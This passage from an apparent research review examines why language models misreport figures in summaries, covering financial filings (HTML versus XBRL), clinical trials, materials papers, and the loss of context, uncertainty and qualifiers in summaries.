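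The results for the notes to the accounts, where figures are scattered among explanations and small tables, fit the view better. With HTML, the model was wrong about twice as often on measures from the notes as on those from the main statements, but with XBRL it did slightly better on the notes. In XBRL, a fact from a note is tagged like any other, so its place in the document no longer matters.

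The model also made more errors with larger companies and with those that had more lines of business or operated in more regions. A company with four divisions reports at least five revenue figures, so there are more wrong ones to choose from. In a repeat of the analysis, a newer version of Google's Gemini made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML.

### Completing the joins in advance

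HTML and XBRL versions of a report differ in several ways at once, including the length of the text, the labels and how easy it is to find a figure. Du and Tang separated the effects of these differences. They wrote 432 questions about American annual reports and put each one to six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The answer to each question was total assets, net income or one of three ratios. The models answered every question under twelve conditions, which presented the same facts in different forms. An answer counted as correct only if the value and unit were right and the model cited evidence for every figure it used.

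| What the model received | Average length in words | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| HTML passages chosen by keyword search | 1,686 | 47.2% |
| HTML passages with table rows and cells preserved | 1,363 | 58.8% |
| All the XBRL facts in the filing | 5,373 | 94.2% |
| Only the necessary facts, as text | 14 | 99.5% |
| Only the necessary facts, as XBRL | 14 | 99.6% |
| The necessary facts and many others, as text | 1,678 | 99.8% |

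The models made almost no mistakes when each figure was already joined to its full description, even though three of the five kinds of question required a calculation. This is further evidence that poor arithmetic is not the main problem. The benefit came from the full descriptions. XBRL itself added almost nothing, since the models did equally well with a short text containing the same facts. With a simple list of names and values, they scored 99.3%.

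Length didn't matter much either. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% when Du and Tang surrounded the necessary facts with real but irrelevant ones from the same filing. In another test with 99 questions, they changed the correct values and included the originals as decoys, labeled with an earlier period, a different unit or one division of the company. The models still answered 99.5% correctly. Models seldom confuse two years or two divisions if each figure has a clear label.

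The jump from 47.2% to 99.5% nevertheless overstates the effect of layout. In 17.6% of cases, the keyword search missed a necessary fact, so no model could have given a properly supported answer. Giving a model the whole filing avoids this problem, but Du and Tang didn't test that with HTML. The requirement to cite evidence also lowered the scores. Without it, accuracy was 57.6% for the searched passages and 95.3% for the full set of XBRL facts.

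The second row of the table comes closer to isolating layout, because the search supplied the necessary facts almost equally often but the program kept the rows and cells intact. This raised accuracy by 11.6 percentage points. It also changed the way the models failed:

| Outcome | Ordinary passages | Rows and cells preserved |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary fact was missing | 17.6% | 16.4% |
| The model declined to answer | 22.5% | 3.4% |
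| Wrong value or calculation | 8.0% | 17.5% |
| Correct | 47.2% | 58.8% |

The models often declined to answer when the tables were broken up, even though the input contained the figures. When the rows were intact, they answered far more often but also gave more than twice as many wrong values. Bad layout can therefore make a model more likely to decline to answer, which in a summary might lead to a missing figure instead of a false one.

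### Where structured data runs out

Structured data is already available for most American filings. Du and Tang found that 99.4% of quarterly reports and 85.3% of annual reports had embedded XBRL tags in 2025, and the SEC publishes the extracted facts for free. Coverage is best for large companies, where it would help most because their filings cause more errors. The largest quarter of companies had about 2.3 times as many tagged facts as the smallest quarter, after adjusting for year and industry.

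But tags don't cover everything. *Resolving the Missing Financial Data Crisis* (2026) reports that structured datasets omit some of the financial information in the annual reports of over 70% of companies, partly because a figure may be in an unexpected section or a footnote. Much of the prose is also untagged. A model that worked from tags alone would miss a forecast, such as the invented company's $400 million to $450 million, if it appeared only in a sentence about the year ahead.

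Companies also make mistakes when they tag their figures. *FinAuditing* (2025) builds a test for language models from errors that an industry committee found in XBRL filings, and 368 of the errors involve negative values. A model that relies on the tags will repeat such errors. The paper also notes that an XBRL filing consists of several linked files and is often too long for a model to process directly.

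Choosing the right label can require knowledge of accounting as well as a clear layout. XBRL International's *Beyond the hype* describes a test in which ten models had to find the figures in company reports and match each one to the correct XBRL concept. DeepSeek-V3 was best at finding the figures, scoring 72% on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong ones. But the best models matched no more than 17% of figures to the right concept. Summarizing in ordinary words is easier, because the list of XBRL concepts is long and many differ only slightly. Even so, a tidier table wouldn't show which of two similar kinds of debt a company means, whereas in an XBRL report the company has already specified it.

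Using structured input therefore means adding labeled figures to the report while keeping its text. Du and Tang's combination of table passages and XBRL facts scored 91.7%, slightly below the 94.2% for XBRL alone but far above the score for any HTML passages. The small loss may be worthwhile for a summary, because the prose explains why the figures changed.

### Clinical trials

Scientific papers have no equivalent of XBRL that covers all their results, so researchers have to test the view another way. They can classify the errors models make when summarizing ordinary papers and count how many look like failed joins.

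In *Automatically Extracting Numerical Results from Randomized Controlled Trials with Large Language Models*, Yun, Pogrebitskiy and colleagues (2024) had language models extract figures from the abstracts and results sections of 110 randomized trials, which assign people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the model had to extract four values, the number of events and the number of people in each group. For a measured outcome such as weight, it had to extract six, the average, the spread and the number of people in each group. Every value had to match the right treatment, outcome and time. For about two thirds of the outcomes in the full dataset, the figures were in tables.

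The best model, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, got all four values right for 65.5% of yes-or-no outcomes and all six for 48.7% of measured outcomes. Its errors fell into three groups:

| Error | Yes-or-no outcomes | Measured outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 34 | 113 |
| "Unknown" when the paper gave or implied the value | 20 | 142 |
| A value where the paper supplied none | 12 | 38 |

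GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones would probably make fewer errors, but the proportions are still informative. In only 50 of the 359 errors (14%) did GPT-4 supply a value when the correct answer was "unknown". It was more than three times as likely to miss a value that it could have found.

The wrong values are harder to interpret. Some came from the wrong treatment group, outcome or time, as the view predicts, but others appeared nowhere in the paper, and Yun and colleagues don't count the two kinds separately. They also found some formatting problems. Models often answered "unknown" when the value was negative, possibly because many papers print the minus sign as two hyphens. Other errors had little to do with layout. If a paper said that 40 people were divided between two groups, a human reader would assume 20 in each, but the models sometimes gave an unrelated number or none.

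In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 36 studies of sepsis. They ran the tests in 2024 with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so these results also describe older models. The models extracted 82% to 92% of the background information without error, but only 28% to 81% of the outcome data. The scoring favored the background information, because an entry counted as free of error if about 80% of it was right, whereas outcome figures had to be exact.

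Missing values made up 73% to 93% of the errors in outcome data, depending on the model, and invented values made up 4% to 10%. The layout of the documents can't have made all the missing values impossible to find. Gemini, the weakest of the three models, improved from 28% to 63% on the same documents when the researchers told it to look for problems in its answer and improve it. However, Gemini's results varied widely between sessions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

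### Alloys and semiconductors

Unit errors are common in materials science because papers use different units for the same property. For example, researchers may give a lattice constant, the length of one edge of the repeating cell in a crystal, in ångströms, nanometers (10 ångströms) or picometers (a hundredth of an ångström). A model that copies the digits and ignores the unit will be wrong by a power of ten.

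Liu, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Grounded Automatic Prompt Engineering for Extracting Lattice Constants of High-Entropy Alloys*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 2,267 papers and report each lattice constant in ångströms. Of the 1,861 entries with a value, 327 (18%) were physically unreasonable, most of them below 1 ångström. The researchers checked 17 of the papers involved and traced most of the bad values to nanometers or picometers that the model had not converted, despite explicit instructions. For example, it gave 0.319 ångströms instead of 3.19. When the researchers had it review this value and a similar one, it answered that both were correct.

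Layout is at most part of the explanation. A unit in a distant column heading is easy to miss, but a unit can also be right beside its number, and Liu and colleagues don't say how many of the errors involved each arrangement. The model could also convert units. In one paper, it correctly converted 0.255 nanometers to 2.55 ångströms, though it mistook a Burgers vector, which describes a defect in a crystal, for a lattice constant, which the paper didn't give. The model seems to have skipped a step that it could perform, as with the power-of-ten errors that one model made in isolated conversions.

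Other errors in the study were clear misattributions. Alloys often contain precipitates, which are small particles with a different composition and crystal structure. For one paper, the model reported a constant of 10.9 ångströms for an alloy, but the figure was for chromium carbide particles inside it. The model made the same kind of mistake with two other materials.

Wang, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature*, counted such confusions. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to extract 47 features of each alloy from 100 papers, and then examined 40 errors in properties such as strength and hardness:

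| Type of error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion, mostly one material's property assigned to another | 25 | 62.5% |
| Omission | 10 | 25% |
| Unwarranted inference | 5 | 12.5% |

Several of the published examples come from ordinary sentences, not tables, so the support for this view is weaker than it first appears. One paper reported that hardness rose from 330 in the "solutionized condition" to a peak of 380 after 50 hours of aging (a heat treatment). The 330 was next to its description, but the model misinterpreted "solutionized", which meant the starting state, and assigned the number to an intermediate stage. When summarizing another paper, the model added a strength of 165 megapascals for the base metal to 244.3 for the effect of particles, and reported the total as a measured value.

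The best evidence in this study that layout matters comes from the features the model extracted well. Even in the simplest version of the system, which did everything in one pass, 98.8% of the extracted values for chemical composition were correct, compared with 88.0% for microstructure, such as the size and proportion of precipitates. Each number in a chemical formula directly follows the element it describes, while microstructural details are scattered through the text and often refer to a sample by an abbreviation from an earlier page. But composition is also more standardized, so the position of the numbers may not explain the whole difference.

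Wang and colleagues also varied how much context the model kept. One version extracted the features in stages and passed only the values from one stage to the next. Another also recorded the source of each value. Recording the sources raised the share of correct microstructure values from 85.4% to 93.4% and cut the number of missed materials from 43 to 13, out of 396. Without the sources, the model could fail to link a phrase such as "the FSA specimen" to the material it described.

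*Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of layout more directly, using the preprint and the publisher's version of 200 papers. The wording of the two versions was mostly the same, but the publishers' pages had more complicated layouts. Twelve extraction systems, most of them built on language models, looked for band gaps, a property that determines how a material conducts electricity.

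Most systems did slightly better with the publishers' versions than with the preprints, the opposite of what we would expect if complicated layouts caused most errors. One system scored 27% on the publishers' versions and 18% on the preprints, while another scored 20% on the publishers' versions and 26% on the preprints. These differences were about as large as the chance variation between groups of papers. Layout seems to affect the results, but not in a consistent direction. The systems were also very poor by current standards, since none found more than a fifth of the band gaps.

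The twelve systems mostly made the kinds of errors that the layout view predicts. Ning and colleagues found 461 cases in which a system reported a number from the paper that was not a band gap, and 394 in which it chose a material whose band gap the paper did not give. They also found 265 cases in which the material or value did not appear in the paper, and only 40 wrong units. Three of the systems relied on Llama 2, an old model that performed especially badly, so these counts are weak evidence about current models.

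Newer models are better at this kind of work. Liu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 46 papers describing 44 alloys of one type, and it made four errors, two of them in lattice constants. But they had left entries with unreasonable values out of the test, so it doesn't show whether the newer model still skips conversions.

The newer models also made a different kind of mistake, which a better layout would not have prevented. One paper gave no lattice constant for an alloy but compared its average atomic volume with that of another material. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used this comparison to calculate lattice constants of 3.194 and 3.195 ångströms. The paper implies these figures, but Liu and colleagues counted them as errors because the task was to report only what the paper stated.

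### From extraction to summaries

Almost all this evidence comes from extraction tasks, in which the model has to find a particular figure, even if it is in an obscure footnote. A model writing a summary can choose prominent figures and leave out any that it can't interpret. Many of the errors in extracting data from medical papers were missing values, which often wouldn't count as errors in a summary.

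Companies usually discuss their results in sentences such as "Revenue rose 10% to $412.5 million in 2025", which already join the figure to its subject, period and scale. A model that copies such a sentence doesn't need the table. This may be one reason why Cao and colleagues found errors in only about one in twenty figures when models summarized these discussions, a lower rate than Farr and colleagues found even with XBRL. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and definitions. Still, the most common error in the summaries that Cao and colleagues studied was a figure that had changed its meaning, which a failed join would produce.

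Summaries also contain more comparisons, and some errors in amounts don't affect these. A model that misses the note "in thousands" can still calculate the right growth rate, because both years' figures are wrong by the same factor. If it takes one of the two figures from the wrong row, the growth rate will be wrong too. Structured input mainly prevented scale errors in the study by Farr and colleagues, so it might prevent fewer errors in statements about trends than in single amounts.

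A better test would have one model summarize the same filings twice, once from HTML alone and once with a list of labeled figures added. If layout causes most errors in summaries, the second summaries should contain far fewer misattributed figures and fewer scale errors. The labels would not stop a model from dropping a qualifier, though.

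## The view that correct figures mislead when context and uncertainty are dropped

A summary of the invented company's report might contain only one sentence about 2025: "Revenue rose 10% to $412.5 million." The amount has the right unit, scale, subject and period. But operating profit fell 12% that year, and the forecast for 2026 includes a possible fall in revenue. Someone who read only the summary would probably think the company was doing better than it was.

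On this view, omissions like these do more harm than wrong figures. They involve no calculation, so better arithmetic would not prevent them, and a model that never invents a figure can still make them. A checker who compared the sentence with the table would find no mistake. Measuring the problem therefore requires checking what readers conclude from a summary, as well as whether its figures are right.

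### Summaries that change a decision

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, compared the decisions a reader makes from a summary with those made from the full source. They used 300 discussions of results from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results and answer analysts' questions. The documents came from the large American companies in the S&P 100 index and covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each document to 20 bullet points, a little over 4% of its length.

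Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, simulated the investor. After reading either the source or the summary, each estimated the probability that the company's shares would return less than −5% ("bear"), between −5% and 5% ("neutral") or more than 5% ("bull") in the next quarter. Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three readings of each text and took the most likely outcome as the decision.

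A decision flip is a case in which the summary leads to a different decision from the source. The flip rate for *N* documents is

Flip rate = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ 1[*cᵢ* ≠ *sᵢ*]

where *sᵢ* is the decision from source *i*, *cᵢ* is the decision from its summary, and 1[…] equals 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Total variation distance measures how far the probabilities moved, whether or not the decision changed:

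Distance = ½ × (|change in bear| + |change in neutral| + |change in bull|)

It runs from 0 (no change) to 1. Two invented cases show why both measures are useful:

| Case | Bear, neutral, bull from the source | Bear, neutral, bull from the summary | Distance | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20%, 35%, 45% | 25%, 40%, 35% | 0.10 | Bull to neutral |
| B | 5%, 20%, 75% | 10%, 35%, 55% | 0.20 | None |

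The summary in case B moved the probabilities twice as far as the one in case A, but only case A counts as a flip, because its source had left the decision close.

Lee and colleagues also had the models read the full source again, to see how often a decision changed by chance. The table shows the average results for the two decision models.

| What the model read | Flips, filings | Flips, calls | Distance, filings | Distance, calls |
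|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source again | 7.0% | 5.7% | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% | 0.153 | 0.128 |
| A summary written to keep context | 21.2% | 22.1% | 0.096 | 0.111 |
| A merger of two models' summaries | 25.6% | 21.7% | 0.121 | 0.114 |
| The better of two summaries, after an audit | 19.5% | 19.9% | 0.096 | 0.106 |

Plain summaries flipped decisions more than four times as often as rereading did. In a smaller test with 150 documents, Lee and colleagues allowed longer summaries of up to 40 bullet points, but the flip rate still stayed well above the rate for rereading.

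One objection is that no human investor took part. The decision models were fairly consistent, since about 90% of their decisions matched when they reread the same source, and both flipped at similar rates. But their instructions barred them from using prior knowledge of the company. A human analyst who remembers last year's margin can supply a comparison that the summary lacks, and can open the filing when something looks odd. However, Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Alessa and colleagues in which text from language models shifted people's decisions about what to buy.

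A flip is also not necessarily a mistake, because the decision based on the full source could be wrong. Lee and colleagues tested their audited summaries in a commercial product that forecasts share returns. The forecasts tracked actual returns 8.3% better with these summaries than with the full documents, while plain summaries made the forecasts worse. A good summary may therefore improve a decision by removing distractions, but the result for plain summaries suggests that many of their flips happened because useful information was lost.

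### What the summaries left out

To find out what was missing, Lee and colleagues used a language model to split each source into single facts and sort them into headline facts, context facts and boilerplate. Headline facts give the main signal, such as a rise in revenue. Context facts change how a reader should interpret a headline fact, for example by giving a comparison, a cause, a condition or an offsetting loss.

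Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the plain summaries. A short summary must leave out most of its source and can reasonably favor headlines, so a lower share of context doesn't prove that the summary is bad.

The researchers therefore took the summaries that had flipped a decision, added some omitted facts and had the model decide again. Adding context restored the original decision for 37% of the flipped filings, while adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts restored it for 16% to 19%. Missing context thus accounts for roughly 20% of the flips, or about six in every hundred filings summarized. The researchers did not test adding only omitted headline facts, which might have helped as much.

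The explanation is weaker for earnings calls. These documents are shorter, and their summaries kept most of the context, but a quarter of the decisions still flipped. Adding context restored 33% of them, against 19% to 27% for the other facts. Part of the problem seems to be that models differ in which information they treat as important. When Lee and colleagues compared plain summaries by four models, each pair of models led to the same decision for only about 75% of documents on average.

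Some of these losses involve words rather than numbers. In one call, executives of the defense company Lockheed Martin described Golden Dome, a planned American missile-defense system, as an opportunity they could not yet quantify, and warned of possible further problems with older programs. One summary presented Golden Dome as a main source of new growth and omitted the warning, which turned a neutral decision into a bullish one even though no figure was wrong. The 31.5% is therefore a rate of changed decisions from all causes, and the share due to lost figures, ranges and comparisons is unknown.

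### Asking for context

Lee and colleagues' simplest remedy was to change the prompt, asking the summarizing model to keep the comparison or condition that gives each number its meaning while staying within 20 bullet points. This cut flips on filings from 31.5% to 21.2% with almost no change in length. The result is the best answer to the objection that any short summary must mislead, because it shows that changing what a summary contains can make it less misleading at the same length.

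The size of the improvement is harder to interpret because the two prompts differed in other ways. The plain prompt required exactly one fact or figure in each bullet point and prohibited combining facts. A model that obeyed it could hardly write "Operating margin fell from 15% to 12% because of higher freight costs", so the prompt encouraged the loss of context. The other prompt also stated that a model would use the bullet points to choose between bear, neutral and bull, and asked for a summary that would lead to the same choice as the source. Some of the gain may come from telling the model what decision the summary was for, which a person who asks for a general summary can't always do.

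On earnings calls, the flip rate fell by an average of only 2.8 percentage points with the prompt, and Lee and colleagues' confidence intervals show that this could be due to chance. A confidence interval is a range calculated from the data by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For Gemini's decisions, the interval ran from a fall of 7.4 percentage points to a rise of 4.0.

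The more elaborate remedy starts with two summaries of the same document, one by GPT-5.4-mini and one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both written with the prompt that asks for context. An auditor model looks for points on which the summaries disagree, searches the source for the relevant terms and reads short passages around them. After at least four such checks, it chooses the summary that overstates less or, if they are about equal, the one that covers the source better. It is not allowed to edit the chosen summary, because in early trials editing tended to damage the context that the summary had preserved. In the Lockheed Martin case, the auditor chose the summary that kept both qualifications.

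Auditing produced the lowest average flip rates, with 19.5% of decisions for filings and 19.9% for calls still differing from the decision based on the source. It cost $9.07 for all 300 filings, compared with $6.69 for plain summaries. But its advantage over the context prompt alone could have been due to chance for both kinds of document, and most of the benefit on filings came from the prompt.

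### How a range disappears

A number from a medical trial can mislead when a summary leaves out its uncertainty. Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo and reports a risk ratio for heart attacks of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.03. The risk ratio is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the placebo group, so 1 means no difference. A summary reports this as "The drug cuts the risk of heart attack by 12%."

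The calculation is correct, since 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. What the result means for a patient depends on the risk without the drug. If that is 5%, the figures work out as follows:

| | Risk ratio | Risk with the drug | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval | 0.75 | 3.75% | Down 1.25 percentage points |
| Estimate | 0.88 | 4.40% | Down 0.60 percentage points |
| Upper end of the interval | 1.03 | 5.15% | Up 0.15 percentage points |

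A summary that gives only the drug's 12% cut in heart attack risk omits the uncertainty, including the possibility of harm, and the baseline risk. Among 10,000 patients with a 5% risk, a 12% cut would prevent 60 heart attacks, but the drug might prevent 125 or cause 15. The same cut lowers risk by 0.6 percentage points for someone whose risk is 5%, and by 2.4 points for someone whose risk is 20%.

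It would also be wrong to write that the drug does not reduce the risk. An interval that includes 1 means the data are compatible with no effect, but these data are also compatible with a 25% reduction. A fair summary might read, "Heart attacks were 12% less common with the drug, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 25% reduction to a 3% increase." The qualifier adds about 15 words, so a summary of any reasonable length has room for it when the result is important.

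A system can also drop an interval when it passes its results to another system. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) gives an example in which agents use five measurements of a reaction rate to correctly calculate an average of 2.00 per second and a 95% interval of 1.80 to 2.20. The summary passed to the next step has a place for the average but none for the interval, and the final conclusion gives only 2.00. The researchers constructed this case to show the fault, so it doesn't show how often the fault occurs.

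Most measurements of how models handle intervals come from extraction tasks. *Kurate* (2026) describes a system that extracts information from trial documents. The system was about 62% accurate on confidence intervals and about 62% accurate on reported percentages, which were among its lowest scores. These scores probably understate its ability, because 88 of the 120 numerical passages in the test contained more than one number and the right answer was sometimes unclear.

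Models also seem to give comparisons too little space. Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, rated how important different questions about a clinical trial are to a summary. All three human raters gave the top score of 5 to the question of how the treatment group compared with the control group. The models gave it 4.6 when asked directly, but the content of their summaries implied only 3.2. The summaries implied 4.6 for the study's implications and recommendations, which the human raters scored 2.0 on average. These examples come from a longer list, but they suggest that a model may rate a comparison as important and still leave it out in favor of advice.

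### Findings that become too general

The sentence "The drug cuts the risk" also overgeneralizes. In the trial, the risk *was* lower in certain patients at a certain dose, but the summary presents this as a general truth. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for such overgeneralizations in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles.

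They classified a text as generalized if its conclusions did at least one of three things: described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), stated results in the present tense, or recommended an action. Many of the originals already did so. What matters is how many more of the summaries did, as these results for 100 medical abstracts show:

| Share with a generalized conclusion | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
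|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Of the original abstracts, 20% had such a conclusion, so the rates for the first three models were 26 to 73 percentage points higher, depending on the prompt. Asking for accuracy made those three worse. Peters and Chin-Yee guess that the word "inaccuracies" in the prompt may have had an unintended effect. The Claude models stayed much closer to the originals.

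Peters and Chin-Yee describe the tendency of Llama 3.3 70B to generalize as 39 times that of the abstracts, which is easy to misread because the 39 is a ratio of odds. The odds are the share of texts with a generalized conclusion divided by the share without one. With the plain request, 89% of Llama's summaries had a generalized conclusion, about four and a half times the 20% for the abstracts. Similarly, the odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for those that experts wrote for a medical journal's news service, but this doesn't mean that the models generalized five times as often.

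The definition is also strict enough to count a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with" as an overgeneralization, though few readers would draw a different conclusion from it. With a plain request, GPT-4 Turbo made 41 such changes of tense in 200 summaries. It replaced a specific or quantified group with a general category in 51 summaries, but turned a description into a recommendation in only 5.

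In one of the more serious cases, an abstract reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 milligrams of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug an effective and safe option for such patients. It omitted the doses, the comparison with a placebo, the period and the finding of no effect on body mass index. The models in this study date from 2023 to early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models.

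Some caution may already be missing from the text a model reads. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B rate, on a scale of 1 to 10, how strongly each of about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion. The ratings for the humanities and social science journals differed little between sections.

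A model that has only the abstract could therefore summarize it faithfully and still overstate what the article supports. The study tested one model's reading of one publisher's journals and did not examine summaries. Abstracts may also be becoming less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) found that the frequency of words such as "may" and "suggest" in machine-learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into use. The drop is consistent with models removing these words, but a change in fashion among researchers could produce the same trend.

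Models also overstated findings when they combined many studies. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high to search the web and draft an update to a German guideline on a rare group of lymphomas. They later compared the drafts with the official revision. The models often described modest effects as practice-changing. They also predicted that a new drug combination would replace the standard one, but the committee listed the two as alternatives.

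Many of the figures were also wrong. Knauer and colleagues counted a trial result as correct only if both the number and its clinical context matched the original study. Gemini got 20 of 23 right and o4-mini-high, whose accuracy fell from 11 of 13 in the first half of its draft to 5 of 13 in the second, got 16 of 26. o4-mini-high scored 99.2% when extracting details from one study at a time, but that test included easy items, such as the journal and year, and gave half marks for some inexact figures. The difference in scores suggests that context is easier to keep for one study than for a long synthesis, but the drafting samples were small and the models also had to find their own sources.

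### Changes in how certain a claim sounds

A summary can keep a claim but change its certainty, as when "may reduce" becomes "reduces". In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models summarize, paraphrase and simplify 500 academic abstracts. They matched each finding in the original to its counterpart in the new text and used GPT-5.4-mini to judge which version sounded more certain. Certainty changed for 15% to 25% of the matched findings, depending on the model, and it rose between 3 and 11 times as often as it fell. In 800 radiology reports, certainty changed for only 2% to 5% of sentences.

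These figures combine the three tasks, so they aren't rates for summaries alone. Belem and colleagues have not fully checked the method of matching findings, but they tested the model's judgments of single sentences more thoroughly. People often disagreed about which of two sentences was more certain, but the model's choices were closer to the average human opinion than a typical person's were.

Larger models still had this problem. When asked to rewrite a scientific finding as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 46%. Human-written news stories about the same findings changed it in 24%, although their writers had not been asked simply to restate the findings. Repeated paraphrasing can make the problem worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five.

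Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the same level of certainty reduced changes in certainty from 64% to 42% of cases in news rewriting and from 51% to 40% in paraphrasing. The rest of the benefit was mostly that the models now lowered certainty about as often as they raised it. This does little for someone reading a single summary, because the errors cancel out only across many summaries.

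The two studies had conflicting results on another remedy, lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of 0 lowered the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%, and they recommend it for important work. Belem and colleagues found that the same setting changed certainty more often, mostly by raising it. The studies used different models, tasks and definitions, so neither result supports a general rule.

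Some recent models make the opposite error and add qualifications that the source does not support. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs that analyzed results, GPT-6 Astra added 1.30 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. Across all the paragraphs, it retracted 7.9% of the original claims. No model added unsupported qualifications when asked only to polish the text.

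Two doctoral students checked some of the revisions against the full papers. Most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. The study tested revision, and a summary has less room for additions, but it shows that asking for caution can produce qualifiers the source doesn't support. These distort a finding just as omitting the source's own qualifiers does.

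Counting cautious words in a summary is a poor test of whether it preserves uncertainty. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese medical videos lost conversational hesitation, while formal expressions of uncertainty became relatively more prominent. Such a summary could sound more careful than the speaker while leaving out the speaker's doubts.

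### Probabilities turned into words

A summary may also replace a number with a word. If a report gives a 30% chance that a project will be late, "a delay is possible" is true, but readers will take it to mean very different probabilities. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), studies of how people use and understand "possible" have found probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

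Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign numbers to eleven expressions of probability and compared the answers with those from older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, but usually gave higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. If a model uses "unlikely" for the probability it assigns to that word, readers will tend to infer a lower probability, which would falsely reassure them if the event is a side effect.

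Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, similarly found that models often used "possible" to express much less uncertainty than people attach to it. Their experiments concerned a model's confidence in its own answers, whereas a summary has to convey the confidence expressed in the source.

Petridis and colleagues also measured how much information is lost when a model turns a probability into words and back. They gave each model a probability, asked for a word or short phrase to describe it, and then separately asked the same model what probability the phrase meant. The full-size GPT-5 models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were off by 4.5 to 7.2 percentage points on average. Four smaller models were off by more than 26 points, which is worse than the average error of about 25 points they would have had by answering 50% every time.

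Even the smallest average error, 4.5 points, could matter for a rare event, since it would nearly double a 5% risk or reduce it to almost zero. The average may overstate the error for low probabilities, and none of these tests involved a document. But if the source gives a probability, repeating the number avoids the problem and adds almost no length.

### Trends and their strength

A trend is easily distorted when a summary drops the comparison it depends on. "Operating margin was 12%" sounds neutral even if the margin fell from 15%, which is bad news. A vague verb such as "surged" can mislead in a similar way, because the reader can't tell how large the change was.

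The best-known counts of such errors come from chart captions and are now mainly of historical interest. Huang and colleagues examined 1,187 captions by six systems, including GPT-4V and Google's Bard, and found at least one factual error in 82% of the captions and 52% of the sentences. These rates include wrong values, wrong labels and outside information as well as errors in trend and magnitude, so they are much higher than the rate of trend errors alone.

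GPT-4V and Bard made fewer errors when captioning charts that printed the values beside the lines or bars than when they had to read the values from an axis. Written reports usually state their numbers, so the captions probably exaggerate how often models make errors when summarizing text.

Models also distorted trends in the *Fin-RATE* questions about company filings, so the problem isn't limited to charts. If a summary gives both years' figures, the reader can at least check the direction of the change and calculate its size.

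## How often figures are wrong, and how much rounding is acceptable

The most direct count of wrong figures in summaries is still the one Cao and colleagues made by hand, checking summaries of 20 annual reports for each of three models from 2023. For each number in a summary, the lead author found every sentence in the report that contained the same value, in any format, and checked whether the number referred to the same thing. If no sentence matched, the lead author searched the whole report. The team had tried to automate this with GPT-4, but it had trouble interpreting the statements.

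Between 3.97% and 6.48% of the figures were wrong:

| Type of error | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context mismatch | 2.43% | 1.59% | 3.28% |
| Rounding error | 0.40% | 1.19% | 1.64% |
| Arithmetic error | 1.21% | 0.40% | 0% |
| Fabricated number | 0.81% | 0.79% | 0% |
| Sum of the four types | 4.85% | 3.97% | 4.92% |
| Total stated in the paper | 6.48% | 3.97% | 5.74% |

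Context mismatch, the most common type, includes misattributed figures. The four types add up to the stated total for Claude 2.1 but not for Claude 2.0 or GPT-4. The percentages are consistent with 16 wrong figures out of 247 for Claude 2.0, 10 out of 252 for Claude 2.1 and 7 out of 122 for GPT-4. If those counts are right, the table leaves out four of Claude 2.0's errors and one of GPT-4's, perhaps because they fitted none of the four types.

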